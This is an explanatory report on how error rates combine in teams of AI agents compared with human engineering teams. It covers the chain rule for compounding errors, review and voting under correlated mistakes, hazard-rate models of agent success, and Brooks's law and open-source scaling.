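# Error rates in teams of AI agents compared with human engineering teams

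## What it means for a team to be reliable

No engineer could design an airliner or an operating system alone. Firms build them with teams of people who all make mistakes, and the products mostly work because enough of the mistakes cancel out or colleagues catch them in time. AI developers now also put language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to work in teams. These models make mistakes too, but a team of them might produce reliable work in the same way.

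The way a team organises its work can decide whether it succeeds. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from an earlier effort. The first attempts in that earlier effort failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Martin reports that a platform fixed this by keeping a shared graph of what remained to prove. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers lack a principled way to tell when a team helps, how many agents to use, or whether one agent would have done better.

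### Agents, tokens, context windows and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a terminal or a search engine to complete a task. The software developer Willison (2025) has a one-line version: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out formally. The agent has a history, which at the start holds only the task. The model reads the history and picks an action, the action produces an observation, and the software adds both to the end of the history:

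new history = old history + (action, observation)

Then the model reads the longer history and picks another action. One example comes from a planning test that takes place in the video game Minecraft, in which an agent has to make a stone wall. The agent looks up the recipe (six blocks, two by three), moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. That takes three turns of the loop, while a software task can take hundreds.

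Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Developers measure work and charge for it in tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The earlier Fermat effort took roughly 6 billion output tokens. The 1,000-agent team took a third of that, so its output alone would cost about $80,000 at list price.

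A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives a limit of 200,000 tokens for the agent that leads its web research. The software cuts off text beyond that limit, so the agent saves its plan to a separate memory before it begins. Each agent in a team has its own window, so five agents can hold five times as much text as one. But no single agent holds all of it, and each has to send the others what it finds in a message much shorter than the work behind it. Kim and colleagues treat this as the field's basic trade-off: one agent keeps everything in a single stream, while a team can explore more widely but loses detail each time it summarises.

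A trace is the full log of an agent's messages, reasoning and actions during a task. Researchers use traces to find out where a failure began. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, its engineers had to use traces to tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools.

An agent team, finally, is two or more agents working on one task, with or without messages between them.

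### Speed, skill and reliability

A team can gain speed, range of skill or reliability while losing one of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons for using more than one agent, and three of them apply equally to engineers: work done in parallel finishes sooner, specialists can each do what they are good at, and a second worker can check or redo the work of the first. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, similarly treats better accuracy and saved time as distinct benefits of running agents in parallel.

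A team can work faster than a single engineer and still be less reliable. Suppose a program has to read a drone's height from a sensor and decide when to open its parachute. One engineer would need two weeks to write it. Two engineers split the work, one taking the sensor and the other the parachute, and finish in one week. But the sensor half reports height in feet, and the parachute half expects metres. Each half passes its own tests, and the parachute opens too late. Either engineer working alone would probably have used one unit throughout.

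Suppose instead that both engineers write the whole program separately and compare the results. They have a good chance of spotting a slip that only one of them made, but they still need the full two weeks, and the firm pays for four weeks of labour. If the firm instead brings in a parachute specialist, the team gains knowledge it lacked, but it also has one more handover where mistakes can happen.

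The team productivity multiplier measures part of a team's reliability. It is the team's accepted output divided by the output of one member working alone for the same time. The pair that split the job appears to have a multiplier of two, but if the customer sends the program back, the pair's accepted output for that week is zero. Ten minutes spent agreeing on units would have prevented this. Those ten minutes are a coordination cost, which is the time or tokens spent dividing work, exchanging messages and merging results.

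A team of agents may outperform a single agent only because it uses more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. A fair test therefore has to give both the same total computation.

Reliability needs a more precise definition than "is usually right". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) explains that in engineering, a claim of reliability covers a stated function, period and set of operating conditions, and needs evidence for all of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws four components from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power use the word. Consistency means behaving the same way when a task is repeated. Robustness means coping when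 conditions change a little, and predictability means being able to tell when failure is likely. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures do limited damage.

None of these is the same as average accuracy. Consistency shows the difference most clearly, because Rabanser and colleagues give a formula for it. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same eight of ten tasks and always fails on the other two, while another has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both average 80% accuracy, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

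Which of the two agents is the better colleague depends on how the team handles errors. The first agent fails on the same two tasks every time, so running it again is useless, but a manager who knows which tasks they are can give them to somebody else. The second agent is harder to plan around because its failures vary from run to run, but it will often succeed on a second attempt at a task it has failed.

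### How errors meet

The rest of this report often refers to two quantities. The step error rate is the probability that one step, or one part of a task, is done wrong. End-to-end success is the probability that the whole task comes out right. The relationship between them depends on how the members' work fits together, which it can do in three basic ways.

A team's task may require every part to be right. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called such tasks conjunctive in his 1972 classification of group tasks. A standard example is mountaineers on one rope, who climb as fast as the slowest of them. The drone program was conjunctive, and so is any chain in which each worker builds on the previous one's work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician believes it and does the wrong thing,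 and no component seems to have failed on its own. Errors accumulate in this kind of work, and there are more chances to fail when there are more parts.

Steiner called a task disjunctive if one right answer is enough. If five people attempt a puzzle and one solves it, the group has the solution, provided that it can tell which of its five answers is right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which applies Steiner's types to language models, includes this condition in its definition. Redundancy means having several workers do the same work so that their answers can be compared. The usual way to choose among the answers is a vote, which works badly when most of the voters have made the same mistake.

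Finally, a team may use a verifier to check work before accepting it. A verifier is anything that decides whether work is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another agent. When one worker checks another's output, the check is called review. The Fermat team had an unusually strict verifier. Its agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked each submission to the shared project. An agent could make many errors, which used up time and tokens but did not get into the proof. Few jobs have a verifier this good. A test suite finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a reviewer can pass bad work or reject good work.

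Fortuna and Bertalanič stress that their labels describe how a team combines its members' contributions, and the same job can often be done in several of these ways. Three agents fixing one software bug can each attempt a complete repair, in which case one good repair is enough if they can identify it. They can also divide the job, so that one finds the cause, one writes the repair and one updates the rest of the program, in which case all three have to be right. Either way, they can run the tests before they hand anything over. Whoever organises the team therefore has some choice over whether its errors multiply.

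In some tasks, one member's error does less harm to the team's result. When agents search different programs for security flaws, their findings add up, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that one agent's miss does not directly undermine another's work. When members produce estimates, the team can average them so that errors in opposite directions cancel.

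### Four ways to arrange agents

How agents pass work and messages to one another affects which errors spread. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, distinguish four arrangements.

Independent workers never talk to each other, and a final step collects their outputs. They may all attempt the same problem, or each may take a different piece, as when every agent gets its own program to search for flaws. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the final step only joined the outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote. Workers in this arrangement can't be misled by each other's mistakes, but they don't correct them either.

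An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the search and starts several workers, each with its own context window. The workers report back to the lead, which then decides whether it needs more research. Much depends on the lead's instructions. In an early version, the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one worker studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The orchestrator can catch the workers' errors, but Pan and colleagues warn that it is also a single point of failure.

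In a team of peers, members talk to each other directly and nobody is in charge. The AI Village, a long-running public experiment, comes close to this. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). The Village's 27 agents each have a computer and memory files, and they share a group chat, email and documents. Peers can correct one another without waiting for a manager. But the number of possible conversations grows quickly, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents form 10 pairs, and 27 form 351. Peers can also persuade each other of something false, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

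The mixed arrangement has an orchestrator but also lets the workers talk to each other. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes the "agent teams" in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, in which a lead agent delegates to teammates who also coordinate with each other. The Fermat team was a loose example, in which one lead assigned work to 999 helpers and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished. A mixed team can combine the orchestrator's overview with the peers' quick corrections, but it needs more messages than a team that relies only on an orchestrator or only on peers.

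### Where agents differ from engineers

All four arrangements have human counterparts, but agents differ from people in several ways that make it risky to apply what managers know about human teams to teams of agents.

Agents in a team are often copies of one model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. Engineers with different training and careers would be very unlikely to do that. Correlated errors are mistakes that several workers make together more often than they would by chance. Human teams have them too, so the questions are how much worse they are among copies and whether a copy's approval is a useful check.

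Human engineers remember past failures and which colleagues to trust, while an agent starts a new session with only what its files and instructions supply. This raises the questions of whether good notes can replace experience, and whether a team of agents can learn whose work needs a second look when its members have no reputations at stake.

Hiring an engineer takes months, and the new engineer needs time to become useful, whereas starting another agent takes a moment and the copy is as capable as the original. This might make redundancy practical everywhere, or a team that can grow at will might just reach the limits of coordination sooner.

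Agents also exchange messages in seconds, but Anthropic points out that passing on context takes an agent about as long as acting on it. A long meeting can be worthwhile in a human firm because the work that follows takes much longer. If explaining a task takes an agent as long as doing it, it is unclear when delegating is worthwhile.

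## The mathematics of combined error rates

Conjunctive tasks, in which every part has to be right, have the simplest arithmetic. If the step error rate is e, a worker gets any one part right with probability 1 − e. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Then the probabilities multiply, and for n parts

end-to-end success = (1 − e)^n

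If a software job has 100 parts and each part independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the whole program is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The formula gives the same answer whether one engineer does all 100 parts or 100 engineers do one each. A team does worse only if splitting the job raises e, as it did when the drone engineers used different units, or adds parts, such as handovers. An error rate of 1% per part becomes 63% for the whole job, a 63-fold increase, even though no worker has got any worse. The 17.2-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues report for independent agents therefore means little unless the reader knows which error rates it compares.

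In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many parts a job can have before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(1 − e). Success falls to a half at 69 parts when e is 1%, and at 693 parts when e is 0.1%. A worker that scores 99.9% on a test of single steps can therefore do jobs ten times as long as one that scores 99%, at the same success rate, even though the difference in their scores looks trivial.

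Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that if errors are not independent, the probability of success lies between 1 − ne and 1 − e. For the 100-part job, that range is 0 to 99%. The job reaches 99% when all the mistakes occur in the same attempts, so that one attempt in a hundred is wrong in every part and the rest are perfect. For a given e, a chain therefore does better when its errors cluster, but review and voting do worse.

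### Review

Suppose a reviewer reads each step before the team accepts it and catches 80% of the errors, which the worker then fixes. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success on the whole job rises from 37% to 82%. A second reviewer who independently catches 80% of the remaining errors lowers the error rate to 0.04% and raises the chance of success to 96%.

Each reviewer of this kind divides the error rate by five. A job with ten times as many parts therefore needs only about one and a half more reviewers per part to stay as reliable as before. Aksu proves a general version, in which the number of independent checks per part grows with the logarithm of the number of parts. Without checks, splitting work at several levels sharply lowers the chance of success. In one of Aksu's examples, each worker is right 55% of the time, and combining three workers' results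 succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of overall success is 15% with one level of splitting and 0.3% with two.

The 96% figure assumes that the second reviewer is independent of the first, which is a strong assumption. The remaining errors are ones the first reviewer missed, so they are probably hard to see. If the second reviewer catches only a fifth of them, the step error rate is 0.16% and the success rate is 85%, so the extra review adds three percentage points instead of fourteen. Human reviewers often miss the same faults as each other, and an agent that reviews the work of its own copy may share most of that copy's blind spots.

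Aksu also shows that no number of reviewers looking at the same evidence can do better than the best possible judgement from that evidence. This is a reason to have a second reviewer run the program instead of reading the code again.

Reviewers also reject good work. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound parts. In 100 parts, it would raise about five false alarms and catch an average of 0.8 real errors, so about six in seven rejections would waste someone's time. The ratio is much worse for a second reviewer because fewer errors remain. An independent second reviewer would raise about 31 false alarms for each real error caught, and one that catches only a fifth of the remaining errors would raise about 125. At some point, accepting the remaining risk is better than adding another reviewer.

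Aksu combines misses and false alarms in one rule for work that a reviewer either accepts or sends back to be done afresh. Accepted work has odds of being right equal to the original odds multiplied by

(share of good work accepted) / (share of bad work accepted)

A reviewer who accepts 95% of good parts and 20% of bad ones multiplies the odds that an accepted part is good by 4.75, from 99 to 1 to about 470 to 1. A reviewer who accepts 95% of all parts, good or bad, leaves the odds unchanged, so the time the team spends on reading and rework is wasted.

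### Voting

Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no question, each errs independently with probability e, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if all three err, which has probability e³, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways with probability e²(1 − e) each. These add up to 3e² − 2e³. If each worker errs 10% of the time, the majority errs 2.8% of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general case in 1785. If each voter is independently right more than half the time, adding voters can make the majority as close to certain to be right as one likes. With nine voters who are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Adding voters who are each right less than half the time has the opposite effect, making the majority increasingly certain to be wrong.

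Independence matters even more here than it does in review. Suppose that a fifth of each voter's errors are common to all three, perhaps because the question contains a misleading figure. Then all three are wrong together in 2% of cases, and in the other 98% they err separately at a rate of 8.2% each, which keeps each voter's total at 10%. The separate errors make the majority wrong in about 1.9% of all cases, and the shared errors bring the total to 3.9%. With nine voters the total is 2.03%, and adding more voters cannot bring it below 2%.

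Aksu shows that correlation creates such a floor only where shared circumstances lower each voter's chance of being right below 50%. If hard questions merely lower everyone's accuracy from 90% to 60%, a large enough vote still gives the right answer, though it needs many more voters.

Researchers often express correlation as an effective number of independent voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, uses 3/(1 + 2ρ) for three voters, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example above, ρ is 0.18, so the three voters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Aksu's formula for any number of voters levels off at 1/ρ as voters are added, or about 5.4 here. The effective number describes only how much the vote share varies, and it can overstate a committee's accuracy. A majority of five independent voters with a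 10% error rate would be wrong 0.9% of the time, but no committee in the example can get its error rate below 2%.

Real models' errors may be far more correlated than those of these imaginary voters. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that most error correlations fell between 0.24 and 0.85 in committees of open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) from different model families. Across that range, if each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote with an unlimited number of agents would still leave 21% to 90% of the original error, reducing the error rate from 20% to between about 4% and 18%. Each added agent would also increase the computing bill.

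It also matters when the vote takes place. If three workers each write the whole 100-part program and then vote on whether a result is right, each of them has only a 37% chance of being right, and the majority does worse still, at 30%. (This is too pessimistic for questions with many possible answers, because independent mistakes seldom match, and two identical answers are then good evidence.) If they vote on every part instead, success rises to 97%. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed this kind of repeated voting in the 1950s for computers made of unreliable components, and researchers have since tried it with agents. Shared errors spoil much of the gain:

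| Arrangement for the 100-part job | Error rate per part | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 37% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 0.2% | 82% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.04% | 96% |
| Two reviewers with overlapping blind spots | 0.16% | 85% |
| Three independent voters on each part | 0.03% | 97% |
| Three voters who share a fifth of their errors | 0.22% | 80% |

Voting on every part takes three times as much labour as doing the job once, whereas reading a part is usually quicker than writing it. The gap widens when workers are less accurate. Aksu considers a worker who is right 55% of the time and a target of 99.9% accuracy. Five independent checks, each of which accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, reach that target with a few dozen model calls, including those for rejected attempts. Aksu puts the number of votes needed at about 1,400. Both methods require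 independence, which may be hard to achieve with either five checks or 1,400 voters.

### Speed and weak parts

A team may accept some extra errors in return for speed, and there is a limit to how much speed it can get. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job which nobody can split limits the gain from adding processors. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, N workers are faster than one by a factor of

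1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose the 100-part job takes one worker 100 hours, of which 10 have to happen in sequence, such as settling the design and merging the results. Sixteen workers need those 10 hours plus 90/16, or 5.6, for the rest, so they finish in 15.6 hours, 6.4 times as fast as one worker. A thousand workers would still need just over 10 hours, and no team can be more than ten times as fast as one worker. Amdahl's law also overestimates the speed-up for large teams because it leaves out the extra messages they need.

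The team productivity multiplier counts only accepted output, so it can be well below the speed-up. Suppose that dividing the work raises the step error rate from 1% to 1.5%. The team of sixteen then gets the whole program right 22% of the time. If it scraps its failures and starts again, it produces one correct program every 71 hours on average. A lone worker takes 273 hours, so the multiplier is 3.9.

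If the team adds a review that takes 12 minutes a part and catches 80% of the errors, then, ignoring false alarms, each attempt takes 16.9 hours and succeeds 74% of the time, so the team produces a sound program every 23 hours. Its multiplier over a lone worker without review rises to 12. But a lone worker with the same review would need only 147 hours, which brings the multiplier back to 6.4. Much of the team's apparent benefit here therefore comes from the review.

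The economist Michael Kremer used the same multiplication of probabilities to explain wages and hiring in his 1993 paper on the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, each worker does one task with a quality between 0 and 1, and the product's value is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together, so one weak part reduces the value of the whole. If one part of the 100-part job goes to somebody who gets it wrong half the time, end-to-end success falls from 37% to about 18%. Hiring a second mediocre worker for the same task does not make up for the lack of a good one.

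Kremer concluded that good workers should work with other good workers. Suppose a firm makes a two-part product and has two workers of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.5. If it pairs workers of equal quality, it can expect 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 sound products. If it mixes them, it can expect 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. An improvement to one part is worth most when the other parts are already good, so small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay.

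The O-ring model does not include reviewers. When a verifier rejects a weak part before assembly, as Lean did for the Fermat team, the weak part delays the product instead of ruining it.

### Does the step error rate stay the same?

All these sums use a fixed e. Nobody can count the parts of a real programming task, but METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has timed skilled people on such tasks and run agents on the same ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the human time in place of the number of parts. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Success then halves whenever the task grows by a fixed length h, the agent's half-life:

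success = 2^(−t/h)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, the half-life h was 59 minutes, or a step error rate of about 1.2% per human minute. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The longest task suitable for a required success rate of 80% is about a third of the half-life, and for 99% it is about a seventieth, or 51 seconds for Sonnet.

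Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. Human success declined more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human curve also mixed people of different ability, which by itself makes success decline more slowly, because the people who still succeed on longer tasks tend to be the more able ones.

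There were signs of trouble for agents as well. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length for 80% success is four to six times shorter than for 50%, where a constant hazard predicts about three times. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

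success = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1) or falls as the task goes on (k below 1). The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. At twice the 50% length, a k of 0.6 gives 35% success, compared with 25% under the half-life model. On short tasks it predicts less success than the half-life model, and the length for 99% success shrinks from a seventieth of the 50% length to less than a thousandth. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% length twenty times longer than the Weibull does, so Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain.

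The data cannot show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the first hour. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 100 minutes, with a constant hazard in each. Overall success is 50% at 26 minutes. At 52 minutes it is 36%, rather than the 25% that a single constant hazard would give, because nearly all the successes now come from the easier tasks. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6, whose hazard falls over time, gives almost exactly the same result. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of this family, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

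METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports repeated runs of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If chance errors in each minute decided the outcome, most tasks would have mixed results. Most of the failures therefore seem to be concentrated in tasks that GPT-5 consistently fails, and neither a rerun nor a vote among copies of GPT-5 would help with those.

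Zhao used repeated runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In the newer data, the result depends on which tasks are included. It also depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own, which Zhao later tested.

Zhao tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of small sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a version that continued to 48 steps, and Zhao ran each version eight times. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. If errors were equally likely at every step, the error rate per step rose from about 0.6% to 1.4% for the same 24 steps. Three further experiments, one with another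 developer's model, gave similar results. The main cause seems to have been the longer list of numbers in the prompt, though it added only 144 tokens.

So e can depend on n, which the chain rule does not allow for. This could favour teams, because a worker who sees only a small part of a job may make fewer mistakes in it, provided the previous worker hands over correct work. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. However, the chains are much simpler than real agent work, and both models were small.

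*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues from 23,392 runs of ten models that success falls faster than the chain rule predicts as tasks get longer. This was true of one model, which succeeded on 22% of long tasks when the rule predicted 33%. But average success across the ten models went from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones and 52% on the longest. If the long tasks are about four times the length of the short ones, as in the single-model calculation, the chain rule would predict an average near 34%, so average success fell more slowly than predicted.

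Sinha and colleagues looked in the agent's history for a cause of rising error rates. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

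The researchers then filled the earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more errors it contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no more resistant to this effect. Sinha and colleagues call it self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

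Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the context helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Developers now commonly build agents on thinking models, so this simple form of self-conditioning may matter less than it did. It is still a reason to give a failing task to a new agent that doesn't see the old history.

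### Errors that workers repair

Under the chain rule, any single error makes the whole job fail. But workers can fix their own errors, as when a programmer mistypes a name, sees an error message and corrects it. A worker's trace could therefore contain dozens of mistakes and still end in a correct program. If workers notice and repair a share c of their own errors before these do any harm, the probability of success becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^n, the same formula as for review. With c at 80%, the 100-part job succeeds 82% of the time.

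Real errors can also go unnoticed for a while. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) model this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* by treating a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good and a chance r of becoming clean again. After 100 steps, about one run in ten has avoided failure if r is zero, compared with about six in ten if r is 25%. At 25%, a contaminated run is repaired before it fails 25 times out of 30, so only one error in six is fatal and the effective error rate per step is 0.5% instead of 3%.

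The numbers in this model are only illustrative. In practice, how often agents correct a mistake in time depends on whether anything alerts them to it. METR's paper found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than a GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat failed actions. In the survival game in *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, though often after much trial and error. They did poorly at preparing for later stages and remembering details when no error message prompted them. No error message alerted the drone team to its mistake either, because both halves of the program passed their tests.

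The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison it cites, a model with 94% accuracy corrected 17% of its errors, while one with 66% accuracy corrected 27%. The more accurate model's errors may have been harder to correct.

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Half of the original errors occurred within the first 18% of the run, which left time to repair them. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains no successful runs, so it cannot show how often teams repair their mistakes. The annotator was itself an AI model, Claude.

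## What the records of human engineering teams show about size and output

According to Amdahl's law, sixteen workers can produce at most sixteen times as much as one. This limit applies only if people work the same way in a team as they do alone, and often they don't. In 1776 Adam Smith described a pin factory in which ten workers, each specialising in one to three steps, made about 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that an untrained person working alone could not make 20. By his figures, the team productivity multiplier was at least 2,400, or 240 per worker.

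### How a team can produce more than its members would alone

Programmers can't work like the pin factory's workers, because a computer can copy a finished function and nobody has to write it 48,000 times. They gain more from knowing different things. Suppose a product needs a database and a website. One engineer would take one week to build the database and three to build the website, while a colleague would take three weeks for the database and one for the website. Either would need four weeks alone. Together they finish in one, so their multiplier is four, or two per person.

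This works only if the two engineers can work independently that week. They first have to agree on an interface, the exact form in which the website requests information from the database and receives it. As long as the interface stays the same, each engineer can rewrite the rest of their part without telling the other. Engineers call parts separated this way modules. If the interface changes halfway through the week, both engineers have to stop and redo some of their work.

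Larger teams also get more out of shared tools. If an engineer spends 40 hours on a program that saves each user an hour a week, a team of 40 recovers that time in one week, while a lone engineer needs 40. A large team can also employ an expert whom no single member would need full-time. A specialist might fix a fault in the encryption code in an hour when a generalist would need three days, but the team saves that time only if the generalist knows whom to ask. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, suggest that open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change, can draw such expertise from a wide community. But they also cite experiments on problem-solving groups in which members beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

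### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system for mainframe computers, in the 1960s. When the project fell behind schedule, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) states the lesson as a law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification but thought it captured the general rule. Some work can't be divided among more people. Newcomers also need time to learn the project, and teaching them takes the existing programmers away from their own work.

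Suppose five engineers have 30 engineer-weeks of work left and will finish in six weeks. Their manager adds three people, each of whom needs four weeks of training that takes up half of an experienced engineer's time. For those four weeks the team works at the rate of 3.5 engineers and gets through 14 engineer-weeks. All eight then do the remaining 16 in two weeks. The project still takes six weeks, and any time the team spends redividing the work makes it later. If there had been 60 engineer-weeks left, the same three newcomers would have cut the schedule from 12 weeks to just under 10, so new people can help if they arrive early enough.

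Communication is a cost that continues after the training ends. Brooks argued that the effort of keeping everyone informed grows with the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for people just as it is for agents. If every pair needs to talk for 15 minutes a week, the time soon becomes impossible to find:

| Team size | Pairs | Hours each member spends talking per week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 |
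| 16 | 120 | 3.75 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 250 |

Real organisations stay far below these numbers. A firm of 1,000 might form 100 teams of ten, each with a leader. The 100 leaders form ten groups of ten, each with a head. If people talk only within their own team or group, and the ten heads talk to each other, 4,995 pairs of people communicate, or 1% of all possible pairs. But a question from one engineer to another at the far end of the firm may have to pass through four other people, any of whom can garble it.

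Dividing software into modules reduces the need for such questions. The programmer Melvin Conway observed in 1967 that organisations produce designs that copy their communication structures, so a firm that wants to keep two modules separate can give them to separate teams. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) cites a study of open-source projects in which, once a team had more than about ten developers, coordination effort grew more slowly than team size, probably because the project had split into modules. Beyond a critical size, the effort rose steeply again.

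The team finally has to merge its work. Version-control software such as Git can usually combine changes to different lines of code automatically, but a person has to decide what to do when two people have changed the same line. The software also can't detect that two lines contradict each other, as when the drone engineers used feet and metres.

In most industrial studies, larger teams produced less per head, as Brooks argued. In their review, Scholtes and colleagues describe a study of more than 4,000 industrial projects, where doubling the team did not halve the time. They also describe a study of 99 European Space Agency projects, where productivity fell significantly as teams grew. The evidence for economies of scale comes mainly from software maintenance, where a team can handle several small requests together.

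### The dispute over open-source projects

Open-source projects have better records than most firms because they publish every change. Git stores changes as commits, each with an author, a time and the edited lines. Researchers often describe the relationship between a team's size and its output as a power law:

output = constant × (team size)^β

As a team grows, output per person stays the same if β is 1, rises if β is above 1, and falls if β is below 1.

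Sornette and colleagues studied 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers with the output in each window. They called this output commits, but *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) established that the data counted edited files, so a commit that touched ten files counted ten times. The average β was about 4/3, so twice as many active developers produced about 2.5 times as much. For the Apache web server, β was 1.5. The effect was strongest in small projects and faded above 30 to 40 developers.

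Sornette and colleagues suggest that one commit can set off others, as when a developer notices a colleague's bug and fixes it. Their other explanation is that a few developers in any project write most of the code, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Total output can then grow faster than the group even though nobody becomes more productive by joining. In the Apache data, however, the spread of individual contributions alone would give a β of only about 1.1, so something else must have contributed to the measured 1.5.

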